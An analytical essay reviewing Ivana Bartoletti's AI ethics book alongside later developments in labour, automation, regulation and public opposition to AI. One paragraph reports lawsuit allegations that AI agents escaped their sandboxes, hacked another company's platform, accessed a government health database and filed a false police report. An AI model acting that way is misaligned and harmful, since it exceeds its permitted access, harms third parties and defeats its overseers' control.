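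The Federation of American Scientists' white paper, *Creating the Health Advanced Research Projects Agency (HARPA)*, also raised the possibility of predicting a mental health crisis in time to intervene. A doctor could use such a prediction to offer an appointment, but the police could use it to detain someone. An unnecessary phone call from a clinic does little harm, so a health service can tolerate false alarms that would be unacceptable in policing.

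Democracies have since adopted a different kind of surveillance on a large scale. London's Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. The force reported that in the year to September 2025 it scanned more than three million faces and made 962 arrests after alerts. Only ten alerts were false, though eight of those involved Black people. Ten cases are too few to measure bias precisely, but the force has good reason to check for it.

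This system avoids Safe Home's problem because it looks for people the police already want instead of predicting who will turn violent. But its accuracy addresses only part of Bartoletti's objection. Nearly everyone the cameras scanned was going about their business, and even a perfectly accurate system would scan them. The police also decide who goes on the list, so they could one day use cameras bought for catching violent criminals to look for protesters.

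### The workers behind the data

The book's publisher highlights the low-paid workers who teach algorithms to recognise cancerous polyps, and Bartoletti writes of "a lot of exploitative and degrading human labour" behind technology. Roughly speaking, a worker looks at thousands of images from inside the bowel and draws a line around each growth, and the model learns from these examples. Hospitals then buy the software as artificial intelligence, although it relies on the work of people whom doctors and patients never meet.

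Generative AI requires more judgement from such workers. They write model answers, pick the better of two replies, or check whether a chatbot has made something up, and developers train the model to produce what the raters prefer. Varsha Bansal reported in the Guardian in September 2025 on the people who do this work for Google's AI through the contractor GlobalLogic. Pay started at $16 an hour for general raters and $21 for those with specialist knowledge, more than data labellers earn in Africa or South America. But the time one rater had for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15, and some raters had to judge answers to medical questions without any medical training.

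A company that can spend billions on chips can afford to give a rater more than 15 minutes to check a medical answer. The time limit is bad for users as well as workers, because rushed raters train the model to give answers that sound right even when they are wrong. Defenders of this industry point out that workers choose these jobs, often because the alternatives are worse. That may well be true, and closing the contractors down would leave many workers poorer, but it doesn't justify rushing them.

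### Automation and jobs

Bartoletti also worries about people whose work AI might replace. She told Walter that AI could "unsettle countries" if automation and robotics contributed to mass unemployment, because the discontent would add to already divisive politics. She gave no date for this. Here she concedes a good deal to the critic who traces populism to economic causes, since she treats unemployment as the source of the discontent.

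AI's ability to do paid work has grown quickly. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from real computer-based freelance projects and counted how often an AI agent's result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, a sixteenfold rise in 13 months. It also reported about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

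A score of 41% doesn't mean that 41% of freelancers are out of work. The projects come with a clear brief, while in most jobs much of the effort goes into finding out what the client or boss wants. Somebody also has to find and fix the six results in ten that aren't good enough. And if animation or data analysis becomes much cheaper, people may order more of it. But an employer can hire fewer people even if AI does only part of a job. If it does half of what five juniors used to do, the employer may take on three.

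Employment studies from 2025 show little damage overall and some warning signs for young workers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard followed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are useful, and found no significant effect on pay or hours by the end of 2024. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The researchers allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm, but other explanations remain possible, such as a correction after heavy hiring of programmers during the pandemic.

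The two findings can both be true. A firm can stop recruiting without changing the pay or hours of its existing staff, so a study of people who already have jobs would miss much of the effect. Both findings also describe a time when the best agents could complete almost none of the work in the *Remote Labor Index*, so they are poor guides to what the systems of late 2026 will do. Mass unemployment therefore remains a forecast, but political trouble may come sooner, because graduates who can't find a first job have a grievance long before the national unemployment rate shows it. A government that watches only that rate will be late to notice.

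## Democratic control, regulation and an anti-AI movement

When Walter asked how ordinary citizens could win back control of the debate about AI, Bartoletti answered, "By talking about it." She thinks people often present AI as complicated in order to keep others out of the discussion. In 2020 she told another interviewer, "We cannot leave AI and its future to the technologists."

Bartoletti doesn't expect talk to be enough, and writes in the book that "it's time for the force of law to intervene". In the interview with Walter, she says that laws on privacy, human rights and discrimination already apply to AI, so her "absolute priority" is a "fitness test" to find out where they fail, especially on automated decisions. New rules would then fill the gaps. She hopes they would spread as the GDPR has, by making countries elsewhere adapt. In the preface, she also asks for international law and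 oversight.

The fitness test is a good idea, though it sounds bureaucratic. Suppose a program rejects a woman's job application because it learned from years of hiring men. European law already forbids that, but she would struggle to prove it because she can see only her own rejection, not the rejection rates for men and women. Requiring employers to publish those rates would help her a great deal, while a new ban on sexist software would do nothing for her. However, the test can only reveal gaps in the protection that existing laws are meant to give. No law gives people the general freedom from persuasion that Bartoletti wants, so a legislature would have to create that right.

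Bartoletti also wants more women at the top of companies and governments, which could well prevent some harms. A board with several women might have asked what an image generator would do with photographs of women before releasing it. But a woman who runs a technology company answers to the same shareholders as a man, so the legal proposals have to prevent most of the harms.

### The ethics industry

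Bartoletti complains that big companies set the terms of the debate. She says the good stories about AI come from their PR departments and the bad ones from whistle-blowers, who may lose their jobs for speaking out.

That division of labour has partly broken down. Some of the most alarming warnings now come from chief executives, such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who in 2025 put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. These warnings may be sincere, but they still help companies choose what is discussed, because journalists' questions to chief executives about the end of the world take the place of questions about how their companies' software treats job applicants.

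Bartoletti's eighth chapter is titled "The Ethics Industry", a good name for the principles, boards and advisers that companies use to promise responsible AI without being legally bound to it. Critics call much of this "ethics washing", meaning that a company publishes principles and says it can regulate itself in the hope that lawmakers will leave it alone. Such arrangements can be fragile. In 2019, Google announced an outside ethics council and dissolved it about a week later, after employees objected to one of its members.

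There is still a case for ethics work. Legislatures take years to act, while an adviser inside a company can see a product before its release, when it is still easy to change. Laws also don't remove the need for moral argument. A tax office legally required to be fair still has to choose which mistakes to risk.

According to the podcast directory Podchaser, Bartoletti took part in a 2020 episode on ethics boards, outside regulation and commercial services that review algorithms much as auditors review accounts. These reviews lack the safeguards of financial audits. The law requires large companies to have their accounts audited, auditors follow published standards, and people who lose money through a negligent audit can sometimes sue. But a company that commissions a review of its own algorithm can choose the reviewer, set the questions and keep the findings secret. Deloitte, where Bartoletti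 then worked, is one of the world's largest accountancy firms and had an obvious interest in this new market. In 2026 she told Patete that talking about ethics "remains insufficient" unless power shifts too.

### Why AI had no anti-nuclear movement

In the preface, Bartoletti asks why there is no anti-AI movement like the anti-nuclear one, and warns that without controls AI "will be just as dangerous, and perhaps more so". A reader on Goodreads quotes her explanation from page 100, that people are "too focused" on the advanced robots of the future to notice "what AI is doing now". The reader found this too brief and suggested that everyone can picture a mushroom cloud or remember Chernobyl, but a loss of privacy or dignity is hard to picture, and that most people will care only after a crisis.

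An expert quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* similarly says that nuclear risk is easier "to wrap your head around" because the weapons' underlying capacity doesn't keep changing. Victims of AI also have trouble finding each other. Everyone in a city threatened by a bomb knows about the threat, but someone denied a loan by a program may never learn that a program was involved. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because climate change is also gradual and hard to picture, and it has produced an enormous movement.

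The claim about danger is harder to defend. A large nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, and none of the harms Bartoletti described in 2020 comes close to that. She could be measuring something other than deaths, such as damage to democracy, but then the two dangers are so different that it is unclear what "more dangerous" means. She could also point to engineered diseases and to AI that people can no longer control, which might be as deadly as a nuclear war. But in citing uncontrollable AI, she would be relying on a fear very close to the fear of robots that she thought was distracting everyone.

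Bartoletti made a milder comparison when she told Walter that AI reminded her of how having the bomb was mostly about a country's standing in the world. That comparison has held up well. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage.

The comparison also suggests how international oversight might work, and why it would be difficult. Nuclear inspectors can keep track of uranium because it is scarce and governments need large plants to enrich it. A finished AI model is harder to track because anyone can copy it onto a disk. The data centres that train the largest models are much easier to find, since they are huge and use as much electricity as a town.

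### The opposition of 2026

Data centres have also made AI easier for protesters to picture. *The AI of our discontent* (2026), in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, calls AI the new nuclear power and data centres its power stations. Anti-nuclear campaigners fought reactors as well as bombs. Like a reactor, a data centre has an address, neighbours and a planning hearing, which social media ranking and credit scoring lack.

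Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. The total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). In April, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed what The Nation describes as the country's first referendum against data centres. Delays may be temporary, so these figures may overstate how much construction the protesters have prevented for good.

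Most of this opposition is about water and power rather than algorithms. Udinmwen (2026), in *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S*, reports that 90% of public comments at hundreds of local government meetings opposed new projects, mainly for these reasons. People who are content with a plan seldom attend meetings about it, so the figure is a poor measure of wider public opinion. Protesters also object to secret deals between developers and officials, and some have campaigned to remove the officials, according to The Fulcrum's *Red states, blue states, same fight* (2026). This objection is close to Bartoletti's view that citizens should decide what AI is for before companies and governments commit everyone to it. However, a resident who only wants a lower electricity bill might be satisfied if the company built its own power station.

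The lawsuit that four non-profit groups filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 has very different grounds. It asks the court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing more advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from their protected environments and hacked into another company's platform. OpenAI took days to notice. The plaintiffs add that other agents got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. They argue that the companies don't understand what they build and can't reliably control it, and they cite the companies' own warnings about cyberattacks, bioweapons and human extinction.

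These are mostly fears of losing control, but Bartoletti might approve of the method. The plaintiffs are suing under a general California law against unfair business practices, which in effect tests in court whether that law is fit to deal with AI. If they lose, legislators will at least learn something about what it doesn't cover.

Both kinds of concern appear in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, organised just before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The signatories say that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, despite warning that it could "concentrate power and escape human control". They also accuse the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges. This resembles the complaint about the ethics industry, with safety in place of ethics.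 In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a decision it could make alone because no law held it to them. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the front.

More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include Rumman Chowdhury, who works on auditing algorithms, Nate Soares, who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone unless people stop building it, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to develop faster. Their agreement about one company does not mean they agree on what to do about AI. The share sale still raised a record sum of more than $81 billion.

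Opinion polls also show both sets of worries. Ortutay and Sanders report that 64% of American adults think AI is developing too fast. About eight in ten say it is very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many want it to protect workers. Protecting workers is one of Bartoletti's concerns. "Human control" could mean preventing machines from taking over or having a person decide who gets a loan, and the poll doesn't distinguish between them. But fear of catastrophe is widespread. In 2020 it would have been hard to imagine a headline like Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

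AI now has an opposition, though not quite the one Bartoletti wanted. It shares her distrust of concentrated power and of decisions made in secret, and her worry about jobs, but none of these three campaigns is mainly about discrimination by algorithms, which takes up much of her book.

### What lawmakers have done

The European Union has gone furthest towards the binding rules that Bartoletti asked for. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and imposes duties on those who supply or use "high-risk" systems, including programs that screen job applications or judge whether someone can repay a loan. The bans have applied since February 2025, and developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025.

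Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were not ready. Under the proposal, the rules would apply by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit, and by August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. But these are the rules most relevant to the harms the book describes, and December 2027 is more than seven years after its publication.

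The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature on 5 September 2024. The convention is the closest thing yet to the international law that Bartoletti called for, but it binds only states that ratify it. Each state can also choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations directly to private companies or deal with those companies in some other way, which is a large concession for anyone who thinks that companies hold most of the power.

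Bartoletti contributed more directly to the Council's work on equality. She and the legal scholar Raphaële Xenidis wrote *Study on the impact of artificial intelligence systems* (2023) for the Council, in which she in effect carried out her own fitness test on European discrimination law. One of their examples is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a biased algorithm helped to flag thousands of people as possible fraudsters and pushed some of them into poverty.

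They recommended compulsory assessments of a system's effect on equality throughout its life. They also asked governments to consider making organisations that use AI publish statistics from which outsiders could detect discrimination, to adjust the rules of evidence so that the burden of proof is fairer, and to let victims bring claims together. These proposals are much more specific than anything in Bartoletti's interviews about the book. They would directly help the rejected job applicant, and they address the worry that a collective view of privacy leaves individuals with nowhere to complain.

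The study's main recommendation was that the Council's Committee of Ministers should adopt a specific instrument on AI and equality, which experts would draft in 2024 and 2025. The committee did so on 4 March 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *AI and discrimination*. CADE's *Council of Europe adopts recommendations on AI equality* summarises the text as calling on governments to prevent discrimination at every stage of a system's life and encouraging ways for people to understand and challenge automated decisions. The study had asked for both. Although Bartoletti and Xenidis proposed the instrument, it is a recommendation and not legally binding, so it lacks the "force of law" that Bartoletti demanded in 2020.

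Data Center Watch counts more than 300 US state bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and proposals in 14 states for a statewide halt to construction. Maine came within one House vote of becoming the first state with such a ban. The ban would not have stopped developers from building elsewhere or given Maine residents a right to challenge an algorithm's decision. Its failure still shows how far public debate can go without producing a law, which is a problem for anyone who hopes, as Bartoletti does, that debate will put citizens back in charge.

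### Bartoletti's position since 2023

On 3 May 2023, in the week that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said he had left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers, Bartoletti published a Guardian article called "Another warning about the AI apocalypse? I don't buy it". She named the erosion of democracy and of shared truth as the biggest risk, and defended the GDPR. This is consistent with page 100 of the book, where she complains about people who worry too much about future robots. It is harder to reconcile with her comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, unless she meant that AI could destroy democracy.

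The incidents in the 2026 lawsuit make her dismissal of such warnings look less justified. They were far from apocalyptic, but AI systems did damage that nobody had asked for. Bartoletti has since become concerned about AI agents herself. She told AI Magazine that they now make sequences of decisions across several organisations, often faster than any human can follow, and that existing regulation was not designed for this.

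Her answer is "non-delegable responsibility". As she explained to AI Magazine, an organisation that deploys an AI agent can't shift responsibility for the agent's actions onto the agent itself, another company in the supply chain or the user who started the task. If a travel company's agent books a thousand rooms by mistake, the company can't tell the hotel to complain to whoever built the model. Courts already apply a similar idea to some employers and hospitals, which stay liable for certain duties even when they hire a contractor to carry them out.

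The principle has a gap because she limits it to "foreseeable consequences". She also says that agents reach their results through chains of small decisions that nobody can meaningfully explain one by one. A company could therefore argue in its defence that it had no way to foresee what its agent would do. Lawmakers could close the gap by making companies pay for any harm their agents cause, foreseeable or not, though this would also discourage some useful products.

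Her remarks on India are harder to reconcile with the book. Aryan (2026) reports in *Technolegal approach of India on AI pragmatic* that in March 2026 she praised the country's approach, which relies heavily on soft guidelines, as pragmatic because AI will keep changing and no one can predict where it will end up. In 2020 she had written that society was "paying the price for our inaction". One Goodreads reader concluded from the book that governments had let technology companies extract data for years before dealing with privacy and were about to repeat the mistake, and India's reliance on soft guidelines carries that risk.

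The two positions are compatible if the law fixes who is responsible but lets them choose how to meet that responsibility. A rule that companies must answer for their agents won't go out of date when the technology changes, while a detailed list of technical requirements might. She told Aryan that the basic principles should stay the same while the framework around them adjusts. Still, the emphasis has moved from making companies obey to helping them govern themselves well, and she was speaking to an Indian newspaper as an executive of Wipro, an Indian company.

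Bartoletti works at Wipro because she thinks anyone who wants to change how companies build and use AI has to work inside them. Writing and advising governments matter, she told AI Magazine, but companies are "where the real decisions are made". This is consistent with her wish in 2020 to see more women at the top of businesses, but she also complained in the book that companies were making decisions that belong to politics. Anthropic defends its place at the front of the AI race in much the same way, and both arguments are hard to assess because outsiders can't easily check what well-meaning insiders have prevented. Part of Bartoletti's job is to contribute to consultations on new rules for AI, so she now helps a large company take part in a debate whose terms she once accused large companies of setting.
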